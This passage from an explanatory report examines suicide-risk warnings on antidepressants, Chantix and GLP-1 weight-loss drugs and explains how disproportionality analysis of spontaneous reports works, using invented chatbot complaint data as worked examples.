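The study tracked rates in whole populations. Even a more accurate count of attempts would therefore not show whether the 77 extra people who were poisoned had gone without an antidepressant because of the warning. Drawing a conclusion about individuals from a trend in their group is called the ecological fallacy. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, a commentary by Pies and George Dawson (2026), gives this as a reason to prefer studies that follow individual patients. Lu and colleagues acknowledge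 the limitation in their study.

### Suicide rates have other causes

A Canadian example shows how the fallacy can arise. Researchers in Manitoba found that after Canada's 2004 warning, young people saw doctors less often about depression and more of them died by suicide. These changes may have happened largely to different people, so they don't establish that the warning backfired. Spielmans and colleagues noted that Aboriginal youth accounted for 74% to 85% of the suicides between 2003 and 2005. In an earlier period, only 6.6% of the Aboriginal young people who died by suicide had received psychiatric care beforehand, compared with 21.9% of the others.

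Britain is a better test, because its regulator went further than the FDA and advised doctors against most antidepressants for under-18s with depression. Antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005. If fewer prescriptions cause more suicides, the effect should have been larger there than in the United States. Spielmans and colleagues describe a study by Wheeler and colleagues, who found no change in the trend of suicides among 12- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales, or in hospital admissions for self-harm in England. The suicide data ended in 2005, and deaths at that age are few, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed. The admissions data are stronger evidence, because a rise in self-harm as large as the one Lu and colleagues estimated should have been easier to see after a steeper fall in prescribing.

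American suicide figures look worse. An article published by the Cato Institute in spring 2026, which calls for the warning's removal, gives an estimate of 2,365 additional suicides among children and 3,593 among young adults. Researchers extended the 1990 to 2002 decline in youth suicide rates and counted the deaths above that trend from 2005 to 2010. The estimate depends on the assumption that rates would have kept falling for eight more years.

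The article also points out that the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since the early 2000s, while the rate among people over 55, whom the warning doesn't cover, rose much less. But lost prescriptions don't explain such a long rise well, because antidepressant use among children had returned to its earlier level by 2009, according to a national survey described by Spielmans and colleagues. The FDA's analysis of the paediatric trials behind the warning was clearly statistically significant, so the article is also wrong to say that the data were not.

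Some defenders of the warning go further and argue that rising antidepressant use has increased suicide attempts. That argument relies on the same kind of population trend, so it deserves the same scepticism. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, complain that the warning's opponents cited several such studies misleadingly, but neither side can settle the matter by comparing one national trend with another.

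### The 2024 review

The most comprehensive case against the warning is a systematic review by Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and included 11 whose designs met their standard for reducing bias. According to MDedge, these 11 measured abrupt changes in trends.

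Seven of the studies found that antidepressant treatment fell by 20% to 50%, according to *Warning labels on antidepressants could have unintended consequences* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The Hospitalist reports that doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40%. The review also reports marked increases in psychotropic drug poisonings and suicide deaths after treatment declined. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* reports 35 adverse findings overall, 8 neutral ones and none in the direction the FDA intended.

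The review's most damaging result is that the warning did not seem to increase monitoring, which was its purpose. Howell reports that doctors monitored fewer than 5% of patients as the FDA recommended, and that the share was no higher after the warning than before. However, only one study had measured this, and HMP Global Learning Network quotes the reviewers' caution about drawing conclusions from so little research.

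The tally of 35 to 8 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 43 findings came from 11 studies, and falls in doctor visits, diagnoses and prescriptions may be one event measured three times. The review also relies on poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts, so the dispute about Lu and colleagues' study applies to it too. Stephen Soumerai led the review and was also the principal investigator of that earlier study, so the review is not an independent check on it.

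Excluding 23 studies is defensible if they were weaker, but a study that is poor at showing when prescribing fell could still help show which patients lost treatment. Selecting studies for their ability to detect an abrupt change would tend to exclude those that compare blocks of years, which provide some of the best evidence on severity.

Soumerai and colleagues conclude that the FDA should reconsider the warning's risks and benefits. Four years earlier, Spielmans and colleagues had argued that the warning was justified because randomized trials found a real increase in suicidality, while claims that the warning caused harm relied on much weaker methods. These positions conflict less than they seem to because, as Lu and colleagues wrote in reply to critics, evidence that a drug increases risk doesn't prove that a warning about the drug reduces it. The trials measured the drugs' effects on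 patients who took them and have no data on how people react to a label.

### The label or the headlines?

Even if the events of 2003 and 2004 caused harm, the boxed warning may not have been responsible. The advisories, the label change and the news coverage overlapped, and Lu and colleagues treated them as a single event. Many news stories used anecdotes and emphasised the danger to children. According to one Washington Post headline, the FDA had confirmed that antidepressants raise children's "suicide risk", although no child in the trials had died by suicide.

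The FDA extended the warning to young adults in May 2007, which gives some idea of what a label does without heavy publicity. Lu and colleagues saw no further abrupt fall in antidepressant use in that group. But the FDA had also added a mention of the danger of untreated depression, so the milder reaction could be due to the gentler wording, or to doctors already knowing about the earlier warning.

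*A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports that SSRI use in Britain and the Netherlands also changed during periods of intense media coverage, most clearly among children and young adults. The changes were temporary, and SSRI use in both countries doubled between 2000 and 2010.

Publicity can also make a warning work. Lu and colleagues mention the news reports that linked aspirin in children to Reye's syndrome, a rare but often fatal illness. Parents largely stopped giving children aspirin, and the disease almost disappeared. A feverish child can take another painkiller, so parents gave up little by avoiding aspirin, whereas a depressed teenager who avoids antidepressants may end up with no treatment.

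### How a warning drives people away

Warnings about other drugs have raised the same concern. Researchers who had reviewed the FDA's earlier drug warnings for the agency wrote in Medical Xpress (2022) that about a third had backfired, for instance by leading patients to go without care they needed. The antidepressant warning could plausibly have backfired in four ways.

Several studies found that doctors diagnosed depression less often after the warnings, in adults as well as children. The Cato Institute article attributes this to fear of lawsuits. According to the article, a doctor who records major depression has to consider an antidepressant, and if the patient then attempts suicide, the boxed warning becomes evidence in court. A vaguer diagnosis avoids that risk. A missed diagnosis could do more damage than a missed prescription, because the patient may not receive therapy or follow-up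 either.

*The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (Fornaro et al., 2019) describes two frightened patients with major depression who refused antidepressants, which may have increased their risk of suicidal behaviour. Two cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Parents may be frightened too, and they usually have a say in whether a child starts treatment.

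A doctor may diagnose depression correctly and still decide that prescribing an antidepressant isn't worth the trouble. This can be a good decision if the illness is mild or another treatment is available. Researchers disagree about how often patients received therapy instead. Lu and colleagues cite studies that found no compensating increase in therapy among young people. Spielmans and colleagues describe a study by Valluri and colleagues that followed 40,309 young Americans with newly diagnosed depression. The share receiving psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%, and the share receiving it without an antidepressant rose from 37% to 44%. The study covered only people with a diagnosis, so it would miss anyone who dropped out of care before getting one.

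Antidepressant use also fell among adults aged 30 to 64, although the warning of increased risk did not apply to them. The percentage fall was smaller than among younger people, but there are many more of these older adults and they use antidepressants more. Lu and colleagues' figures imply that about 80,000 fewer older adults in the study received an antidepressant in the last quarter of 2006 than the old trend predicted, compared with about 24,000 fewer adolescents and young adults. So roughly three quarters of the people who went without antidepressants were outside the age groups at risk. The same publicity affected the older adults, so they are also an imperfect comparison group.

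### A break-even rule

Some simple algebra shows what would have to be true for the warning to help. Suppose a share d of the patients who would have taken the drug are deterred by the warning. Each of them avoids the drug's risk, r, but loses its benefit, b. The remaining patients take the drug as before, and each gains m from closer monitoring. If we measure everything as a change in the chance of a suicide attempt, the average net gain per patient is

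d(r − b) + (1 − d)m

If monitoring doesn't improve, m is zero, and the warning helps only if r is greater than b for the patients it deters. If b is greater than r for those patients, the warning does more good than harm only if m is larger than (b − r) × d/(1 − d).

This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 patients, 600 are mildly ill and 400 are severely ill. The drug causes 10 attempts per 1,000 patients in each group. It prevents 4 per 1,000 among the mildly ill and 30 per 1,000 among the severely ill. The warning deters 300 patients, so d is 0.3, and m is zero.

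| Who is deterred | Average r − b, per 1,000 deterred | Net effect on attempts | Monitoring gain (m) needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only mildly ill patients | +6 | 1.8 fewer | None |
| A random 300 | −4.4 | 1.3 more | 1.9 per 1,000 |
| Only severely ill patients | −20 | 6 more | 8.6 per 1,000 |

The drug, the warning and the total fall in prescriptions are the same in all three rows, yet the warning can do good or harm. A figure such as "treatment fell by 31%" therefore can't settle the dispute.

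The evidence suggests that the American warning was closer to the first row than the last. When his prediction about suicides failed, Gibbons wrote that the real question was whether the most severely ill children were getting treatment. Kafali and colleagues later studied this, as Spielmans and colleagues recount, using a national survey in which parents rated how badly their children were struggling. Antidepressant use fell from about 2.25% of children to about 1.75% after the warning, but the whole fall was among children without severe impairment. Similarly, Valluri and colleagues found that antidepressant use in the six months after diagnosis fell from 42% to 35%, with no significant fall among patients with major depression.

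This is fairly reassuring, but it has some gaps. Parents' ratings of impairment don't measure suicide risk, and parents often don't know that a child is suicidal. If doctors also became less willing to diagnose major depression, some severely ill patients may have moved into a milder category, which could have hidden a fall in treatment. Case (2014), in *More data needed to interpret link between suicide and FDA warning*, was among those who wanted more information from Lu and colleagues, and he proposed analysing users and non-users of antidepressants separately. Lu and colleagues considered this but rejected it because the warning had probably changed who was in each group. For example, if the less severely ill had stopped taking the drugs, the remaining users would be sicker on average even if nobody's condition had changed.

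We can roughly estimate r − b from the trials. Patients on placebo avoid the drug's risk but also miss its benefit, so the difference between the drug and placebo groups is a net figure. For children, it was about 20 extra cases of suicidality per 1,000 treated, which suggests r is greater than b. For adults aged 25 to 64, the drugs appeared slightly protective, with 1.5 fewer cases per 1,000. Applying the trial results to the people who went without antidepressants in Lu and colleagues' study, and using the under-25 figure for everyone aged 18 to 29, gives about 240 fewer cases among the young and 120 more among adults. Most of these would be suicidal thoughts rather than attempts.

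This calculation favours the warning, but it probably underestimates b. Placebo patients in trials see a clinician regularly, while a deterred patient may see nobody. Untreated depression can also last months or years longer than a short trial. The two sides could therefore agree about every trial and still disagree about the warning, because they have different views of what happens to a teenager who never starts treatment.

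The value of m is uncertain too. The Cato Institute article quotes the FDA's reply to its authors' request to remove the warning. The agency said that a patient who becomes suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant may be reacting to the drug, and that a doctor who doesn't know this might raise the dose and make matters worse. Avoiding that mistake helps the patient but requires no extra appointments, so counts of monitoring visits would miss the benefit. This means m could be above zero even though monitoring didn't increase. Nobody seems to have measured how often the warning prevents this mistake.

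### The warning in 2026

The US boxed warning was still in force as of 31 July 2026, according to Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*. The Cato Institute article proposes moving its information to the ordinary warnings section of the label, where doctors would still find it. The FDA has held a private listening session with people who had petitioned it about antidepressants, according to Public Citizen's *Presentation at the FDA's Virtual Listening Session With Antidepressant Petitioners*. Public Citizen's petition asked for balanced warnings about use in pregnancy.

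Political pressure comes from both sides. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, announced a plan in May to help people who want to stop taking SSRIs and similar drugs. Pies and Dawson note that Kennedy had told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behaviour, which it doesn't. When the health secretary misdescribes a warning, it can easily deter patients for whom the FDA never intended it.

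Britain is making its warnings more prominent. In October 2026 the MHRA announced that antidepressant leaflets would carry a boxed warning pointing readers to the information on suicidal thoughts, after patients and families complained about how the leaflets explained the risks. The regulator also expects manufacturers to put a card in or on the box explaining how and when to get help. It said the aim was "not to discourage use" and told patients not to stop taking the drugs without speaking to a health professional. From 2027, patients will receive a separate leaflet on risks and benefits at the first appointment where they discuss antidepressants, when a doctor can answer questions.

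## Smoking and weight-loss drugs: suicide warnings that were later withdrawn

The boxed warning on antidepressants is based on randomized trials. Two other American warnings about suicidality were based on weaker evidence. The warning on Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, came from case reports, and the one on several weight-loss drugs came from experience with older products. The FDA removed the Chantix boxed warning in 2016, and in January 2026 it asked manufacturers to delete the weight-loss warning.

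Before the FDA decided on the weight-loss drugs, researchers searched databases of spontaneous reports for evidence of a risk and got conflicting results. They used disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. Anyone with a large collection of chatbot complaints could apply the same test and make the same mistakes.

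### The reports about Chantix

Chantix (varenicline) went on sale in the United States after its approval in 2006. European officials alerted the FDA to problems with the drug in 2007, according to UNIAD's *Suicide Warnings for 2 Anti-Smoking Drugs*. That September, the musician Jeffrey Carter Albrecht was killed by a neighbour who complained that Albrecht had been banging on the door and ranting. Albrecht's girlfriend said Chantix had made him hostile. The case received wide publicity, and many similar reports followed.

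By July 2009 the FDA had 98 reports of suicide and 188 of attempted suicide among people taking Chantix. It had 14 reports of suicide and 17 of attempted suicide for Zyban, a brand of the antidepressant bupropion that doctors also prescribe to smokers. The agency ordered a boxed warning for both drugs after reviewing such reports, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Psychiatric, Suicide Risks Lead to Warning on Smoking-Cessation Drugs* (2009).

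Chantix had about nine times as many reports of suicides and attempts as Zyban, but that doesn't mean it was nine times as dangerous. Health24 gives 4,762 reports of serious psychiatric events for Chantix and 527 for Zyban and its generic versions. If those totals include the suicides and attempts, then suicides and attempts made up about 6% of the psychiatric reports for each drug. This doesn't show that either drug is safe, since two equally dangerous drugs would also have similar shares.

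The effects of the drugs also couldn't be separated from the effects of giving up smoking using the reports alone. People who try to quit can become depressed, agitated or suicidal even without medication, as the FDA (2016) later explained, and this happens more often to people with a history of mental illness. The FDA therefore required the manufacturers to run a large trial when it imposed the warning.

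### What the trial found

The trial, called EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,058 smokers in 16 countries to Chantix, Zyban, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and researchers followed the patients for another 12. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which treatment.

About half the participants, 4,074 people, had a stable psychiatric diagnosis. Of these, about 70% had a mood disorder such as depression, 19% an anxiety disorder and 9% a psychotic disorder. Recruiting so many people with psychiatric diagnoses avoided the usual problem of having too few vulnerable people to study. The table shows the share of patients in each group who had a clinically significant psychiatric side effect.

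| Patients | Chantix | Zyban | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Chantix showed no sign of harm in people without a diagnosis. Among those with one, side effects were 2.7 percentage points more common on Chantix than on placebo, or about one extra case for every 37 patients. With roughly 1,000 patients on each treatment, a difference that size is on the borderline of what chance could produce.

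A more typical trial could easily have missed it. If only one participant in ten had had a psychiatric diagnosis, the same percentages would have averaged 4.0% on Chantix and 4.6% on placebo, and the drug would have looked slightly protective.

The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, and European regulators had already dropped theirs, according to Perrone (2016), in *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*. But the FDA did not declare the drug free of psychiatric risk. It said the risk was lower than previously suspected but still present, especially in people with current or past mental illness, and it kept a description of the side effects in the ordinary warnings section, along with the trial results. Most of the side effects had not been serious, and the agency judged that the benefits of quitting outweighed them. (Zyban still has a boxed warning, because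 it contains an antidepressant.)

The trial also suggests how much harm the warning may have done. Among patients with a psychiatric diagnosis, 18% of those on Chantix stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 13% on the patch and 8% on placebo. If the warning led 1,000 such smokers to try to quit without treatment instead of with Chantix, about 27 fewer would have had a significant psychiatric side effect, but about 100 fewer would have stopped smoking. If they had used the patch instead of Chantix, about 24 fewer would have had such a side effect and about 50 fewer would have stopped smoking.

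Smokers without a psychiatric diagnosis got no psychiatric benefit from avoiding Chantix. Of 1,000 who went without treatment because of the warning, about 140 who could have quit would have kept smoking.

### Comparing shares of reports

In an invented example, a regulator holds 10,000 reports about chatbots. Of these, 400 concern Model A, and 40 of those describe delusions. The formulas below use the letters in the table.

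| | Delusions | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (a) | 360 (b) | 400 |
| Other models | 240 (c) | 9,360 (d) | 9,600 |
| All models | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

Delusions make up 10% of the reports about Model A and 2.5% of the reports about other models. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.10/0.025 = 4.0

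The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, so it divides the delusion reports by the reports of everything else:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (40/360) / (240/9,360) = 4.3

The two measures are close when the harm is a small part of the reports, and they move apart as it becomes a larger part. The 95% interval for the ROR is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which gives 3.1 to 6.2 here. The smallest of the four counts does most to determine the width, so an interval based on 4 delusion reports would be much wider than one based on 40.

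The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected, E, if delusions were as common in reports about Model A as in the whole database. Model A accounts for 4% of all reports, so the expected number is 4% of 280, or 11.2:

E = (a + b)(a + c)/(a + b + c + d) = 400 × 280/10,000 = 11.2

IC = log₂[(O + ½)/(E + ½)] = log₂(40.5/11.7) = 1.8

An IC of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each additional 1 means a doubling.

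*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds for an alert: a lower end of the 95% interval above 1 for the PRR or ROR, usually with at least three reports, or above 0 for the IC. Model A would set off an alert by any of these tests.

In *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, Candore, Monzon and colleagues checked alerts from the European database against a list of known side effects, and most didn't match. When an alert required at least three serious reports, there were 44,826 alerts, and about 10% matched a known side effect. Requiring at least five raised the share to 14% but detected fewer of the known side effects. Some of the unmatched alerts may be real side effects that nobody has confirmed yet. Under-reporting was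 a bigger limitation, since only about a fifth of the 37,154 known side effects had any reports in the database.

### Why analysts shrink small counts

The added halves in the IC formula make little difference to Model A. Without them, the ratio of observed to expected reports would be 3.6 instead of 3.5. They matter when the expected number is tiny because, as Norén and colleagues point out, the ratio is then very sensitive to chance.

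Suppose a little-used chatbot has one report of delusions when 0.02 would be expected, and a popular one has 50 when 1 would be expected. Both have 50 times the expected number, but the single report could easily be a coincidence. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers reduces the first ratio to 2.9 (1.5/0.52) but the second only to 34 (50.5/1.5). Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the ratio towards 1, which means no association.

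A drug database contains reports on thousands of products and thousands of medical problems, so it has millions of possible pairs. For most of them, the expected number of reports is well below one. Without shrinkage, chance pairings would top a list ranked by the ratio.

Analysts also look at the lower end of the IC's interval. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, gives a common approximation for it:

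IC − 3.3 × (O + ½)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + ½)^(−3/2)

For Model A this is 1.3, well above zero. For the chatbot with a single report it is −2.3, so there would be no alert. However, shrinkage also delays detecting a real harm in a small group, because the group's first few reports carry little weight.

### Looking for one affected group

To find out whether Model A's delusion reports are concentrated in one age group, the regulator can repeat the calculation for minors and adults separately.

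| Age | Delusions in reports about Model A | Delusions in reports about other models | PRR | ROR (95% interval) | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 6.0 | 8.1 (4.8 to 13.7) | 1.9 |
| Adults | 10 of 300 | 195 of 8,700 | 1.5 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) | 0.5 |
| All ages | 40 of 400 | 240 of 9,600 | 4.0 | 4.3 (3.1 to 6.2) | 1.8 |

The disproportion is mainly among minors. The adult figure is slightly raised, but its interval includes 1, so chance could explain it.

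In this example the total for all ages already triggers an alert, and splitting it by age only shows which age group to investigate. But suppose Model A were more popular with adults, and delusions appeared in 40 of 1,900 reports from adults and 15 of 100 from minors. The PRR for all ages would be 1.1, which would not trigger an alert. For minors it would be 3.0, and the ROR's interval (1.8 to 6.3) would be well above 1.

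Analysts can instead stratify by age, calculating the expected number separately for each age group and then combining the results. In the table, this raises the expected number of delusion reports from 11.2 to 14.3, because minors report delusions more often whichever model they use, and they send in an unusually large share of Model A's reports. The adjusted ratio of 2.8 is therefore fairer than the original 3.6, but it still averages a large disproportion in minors with a small one in adults.

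Researchers have compared the two approaches by checking how well each detects side effects already known to be real. Analyzing subgroups separately consistently did better than stratification, according to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017). In large international databases, subgroup analysis also found more real side effects than an unadjusted analysis, with a smaller share of false alarms. This benefit may disappear in small databases, where each subgroup has few reports. Age and country were the most promising ways to divide the data.

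The EMA recommends screening reports about children separately and highlighting results that are significantly higher than those for adults. Because there are fewer reports about children, it also suggests requiring fewer of them to trigger an alert.

Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, searched much more broadly, dividing 15.4 million reports from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, by age, sex, body weight, pregnancy, underlying illness, country and region. To limit false alarms from so many comparisons, they used a 99.9% interval for each subgroup instead of the usual 95%. They also required the ratio of observed to expected reports to be at least twice as high in the subgroup as in everyone else.

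Experts reviewed the 354 highest-priority results and judged seven strong enough to publish. One was muscle jerks in people aged 75 and over who took the antibiotic levofloxacin. Many of the others had a more ordinary explanation. Sometimes the subgroup was more likely to be taking another drug that caused the problem, and in one case men and women were taking the same drug for different diseases.

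None of the seven involved a group defined by underlying illness, although the experts reviewed 60 such results. Reports in VigiBase don't reliably list a patient's other illnesses, so the researchers had to infer them from the purpose of each drug the patient was taking. Reports about chatbots may have the same weakness, since they are more likely to include a user's age than a history of psychosis, especially an undiagnosed one.

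Sandberg and colleagues also looked only for disproportions that appeared in a subgroup but not in the full database. Under that rule they would have ignored the minors in the table above, because the total for Model A already gives an alert. They acknowledge that the rule may miss some groups at risk and suggest reconsidering it.

### The weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide, liraglutide and tirzepatide imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar after meals and acts on the parts of the brain that control appetite. Doctors prescribe them for type 2 diabetes and for weight loss. The US labels of the weight-loss versions (Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound) had carried a warning about a possible risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour since their approval. The FDA (2026) explains that the warning was based on reports about various older weight-loss medicines. The labels of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes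 had no such warning.

In 2023 the Icelandic Medicines Agency learned of cases of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking liraglutide or semaglutide. EMA began a review that July, and so did the FDA, which had received reports of its own. More than 20 million people a year were taking the two drugs, so some would have become suicidal even if the drugs were harmless.

Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, searched VigiBase, a database of 36 million reports. They found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, while their totals imply that about 65 would be expected. The alert for semaglutide therefore came from about 29 extra reports. They found no alert for liraglutide.

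Reports in the European database gave nearly the opposite ranking. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* (Ruggiero and colleagues, 2024) compared GLP-1 drugs with one another and found that reports about liraglutide were more likely to involve suicidal events than reports about semaglutide. The table gives the main results of both studies.

| Database | Drug | Compared with | Harm | ROR (95% interval) |
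|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Semaglutide | All other drugs | Suicidal thoughts | 1.45 (1.18 to 1.77) |
| WHO | Liraglutide | All other drugs | Suicidal thoughts | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |
| WHO | Semaglutide | Metformin (a diabetes drug) | Suicidal thoughts | 3.86 (2.91 to 5.12) |
| European | Semaglutide | Dulaglutide (another GLP-1 drug) | Suicidal events | 2.05 (1.40 to 3.01) |
| European | Liraglutide | Dulaglutide | Suicidal events | 3.98 (2.73 to 5.82) |
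| European | Semaglutide | Liraglutide | Suicidal events | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.69) |

Studies of the FDA's database disagreed too. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*, a review of the research, describes one that found a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 3.26 for suicidal thoughts with liraglutide. But *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found no safety signal for suicidal thoughts or attempts with any GLP-1 drug used for weight loss. It did find an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide with liraglutide (interval 7 to 47), but this was based on very few cases, and the researchers considered it unstable.

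Even in trials, the result could depend on how researchers measured suicidality. In pooled trials of liraglutide, 9 of the 3,384 people on the drug and 2 of the 1,941 on placebo reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to a review by Schoretsanitis and colleagues. With so few cases, chance could easily produce even a difference this large (0.27% against 0.10%). When researchers used a standard questionnaire on suicidality, the rate was 1.0% in both groups, according to the same review.

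### Who chooses the product

A disproportion can arise just because a product's users differ from those of its competitors. In medicine, the most common form of this is confounding by indication, where the illness that leads someone to take a drug also raises the risk of the supposed side effect. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of diabetes drugs and pancreatitis, which diabetes itself makes more likely. They also describe channelling, where doctors give a newer drug to patients who are more seriously ill.

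Channelling alone could produce the result in the Model A example. Suppose no chatbot causes delusions, but 40% of reports from people with a history of psychosis mention delusions, compared with 1% of other reports. If people with that history sent in 23% of the reports about Model A and just under 4% of the reports about other models, Model A's PRR for delusions would be 4.0. These people might have chosen Model A because its replies were more patient or because it discussed strange ideas more readily.

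Schoretsanitis and colleagues tried to address this by comparing semaglutide with other drugs for diabetes and obesity. The disproportion grew, with RORs between 3.9 and 5.6. This makes diabetes or obesity a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the patients. About a third of the people in the semaglutide reports may have been taking it for an unapproved purpose, so they may have had little in common with the typical patient on metformin.

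Reports that also mentioned an antidepressant had an ROR of 4.45. Without those reports, the ROR fell to 1.28, and the interval for the IC included zero. Schoretsanitis and colleagues thought semaglutide might affect people with depression or anxiety differently, and suggested adding a precaution for patients with psychiatric disorders. If so, this would be the kind of subgroup harm regulators want to catch. But people on antidepressants are more likely to have suicidal thoughts whatever else they take, and only 14 of the 107 people in the semaglutide reports of suicidality were taking one. We can't tell from the reports which explanation is right.

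Health records allow a fairer comparison. The FDA describes an earlier study of Chantix in which researchers matched each new user with a person starting nicotine replacement, based on age and other personal characteristics, other illnesses and psychiatric history. They then compared how often each group was admitted to hospital for psychiatric problems. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records, and counting admissions misses people who had frightening thoughts but never went to hospital.

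### When the other reports change

A disproportion can also grow or vanish when nothing has happened to the people using the product, for instance because of publicity about a particular harm. If news coverage brought in 40 more reports of delusions with Model A, the PRR would rise from 4.0 to 7.3. General publicity is less of a problem. If it doubled every kind of report about Model A, delusions would still make up 10% of them, and the PRR would stay at 4.0.

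Schoretsanitis and colleagues' data ran until 30 August 2023, almost two months after the European review began, so news of the review may have prompted some of the reports. The share of semaglutide reports involving suicidality had reached 0.8% that year. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the disproportion in reporting over time to see whether it appeared before or after the publicity.

Large numbers of reports about one harm can hide another, an effect called masking. If a software fault led to 1,600 extra complaints about Model A, the 40 delusion reports would make up only 2% of its total, and the PRR would fall to 0.8. An extra 1,000 delusion reports about a competing model would also mask the harm, lowering Model A's PRR to 0.85 even though its users would be no safer.

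Masking probably helps explain why semaglutide's ROR was so much higher when it was compared with metformin. The full database includes psychiatric drugs, whose reports presumably often mention suicidal thoughts, so the share of semaglutide reports that mention them looks less unusual. Widely used drugs can also distort a database because they generate so many reports. In a Chinese database described in *A stratification method based on clustering*, two common antibiotics accounted for more than 10% of all reports.

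Subgroup analysis can make masking worse. EMA warns that an analysis limited to the main users of a class of medicines may fail to detect a harm that the whole class causes. If nearly all the reports from lonely teenagers concerned companion chatbots, and all companion chatbots made them more isolated, no single chatbot would stand out. EMA suggests also checking the group's reports against the full database, which reduces this problem. But that check can't detect a harm that every chatbot in the database causes equally.

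### Neither a rate nor a cause

The PRR calculation uses no information about exposure, so a PRR of 4.0 doesn't mean that users of Model A are four times as likely to have delusions. The result would be the same whether Model A had 50,000 users or 50 million. If the developer fixed a fault that had caused 200 of the 360 other complaints, the PRR would double to 8.0 with no change in the number of delusion reports.

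A low reporting odds ratio (ROR) does not prove that a drug is safe. In VigiBase, semaglutide's ROR was 0.16 for suicide attempts and 0.10 for completed suicide. If these ratios measured risk, the second would mean that semaglutide prevented nine in ten suicides. More likely, people report its effects on the stomach and gut so often that other harms make up a small share of its reports.

Researchers often forget these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 randomly selected disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug caused harm or drew unjustified conclusions about treatment. An alert can also turn out to be wrong. Early analyses found a disproportionate number of reports of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for cholesterol. According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*,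 later studies found no increased risk.

The method works best for rare conditions that drugs often cause, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. For problems that are already common, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend using health records instead. Suicidal thoughts, depression and loneliness are all common, so the method is poorly suited to the chatbot harms people worry about most.

### Why the FDA dropped the weight-loss warning

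The FDA first reviewed individual trials of GLP-1 drugs and found no link with suicidality, but each trial had too few cases for a precise estimate. The agency therefore combined 91 placebo-controlled trials, in which 60,338 people took a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 took a placebo. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

The FDA also used insurance records to compare 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. After the agency adjusted for differences between the groups, people on GLP-1 drugs were no more likely to harm themselves deliberately. The result was the same for patients who had both diabetes and obesity. On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from all three weight-loss products.

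The randomized trials and insurance records are much better evidence than the conflicting analyses of reports. Randomization keeps differences between people who choose the drug and people who don't from biasing the comparison, and the insurance records include the number of users. The EMA had also concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't justify changing the product information.

The evidence is less complete for people with serious mental illness. Schoretsanitis and colleagues note that the main trials of semaglutide for obesity excluded people with recent major depression, other severe psychiatric disorders or a history of suicide attempts. The insurance study probably included some of these people, but everyone in it had diabetes, and the FDA's announcement includes no separate result for patients with a psychiatric history. For Chantix, the agency had ordered a trial in which half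 the participants had a psychiatric diagnosis, and a possible risk appeared in that half.

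## Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines: finding the affected group from reports

Myocarditis is an inflammation of the heart muscle. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, made by Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, occasionally cause it, mostly in teenage boys and young men. *Risks of myocarditis, pericarditis, and cardiac arrhythmias associated with COVID-19 vaccination* reports that the vaccine trials didn't detect it, so health authorities discovered it only after the public had started getting the vaccines.

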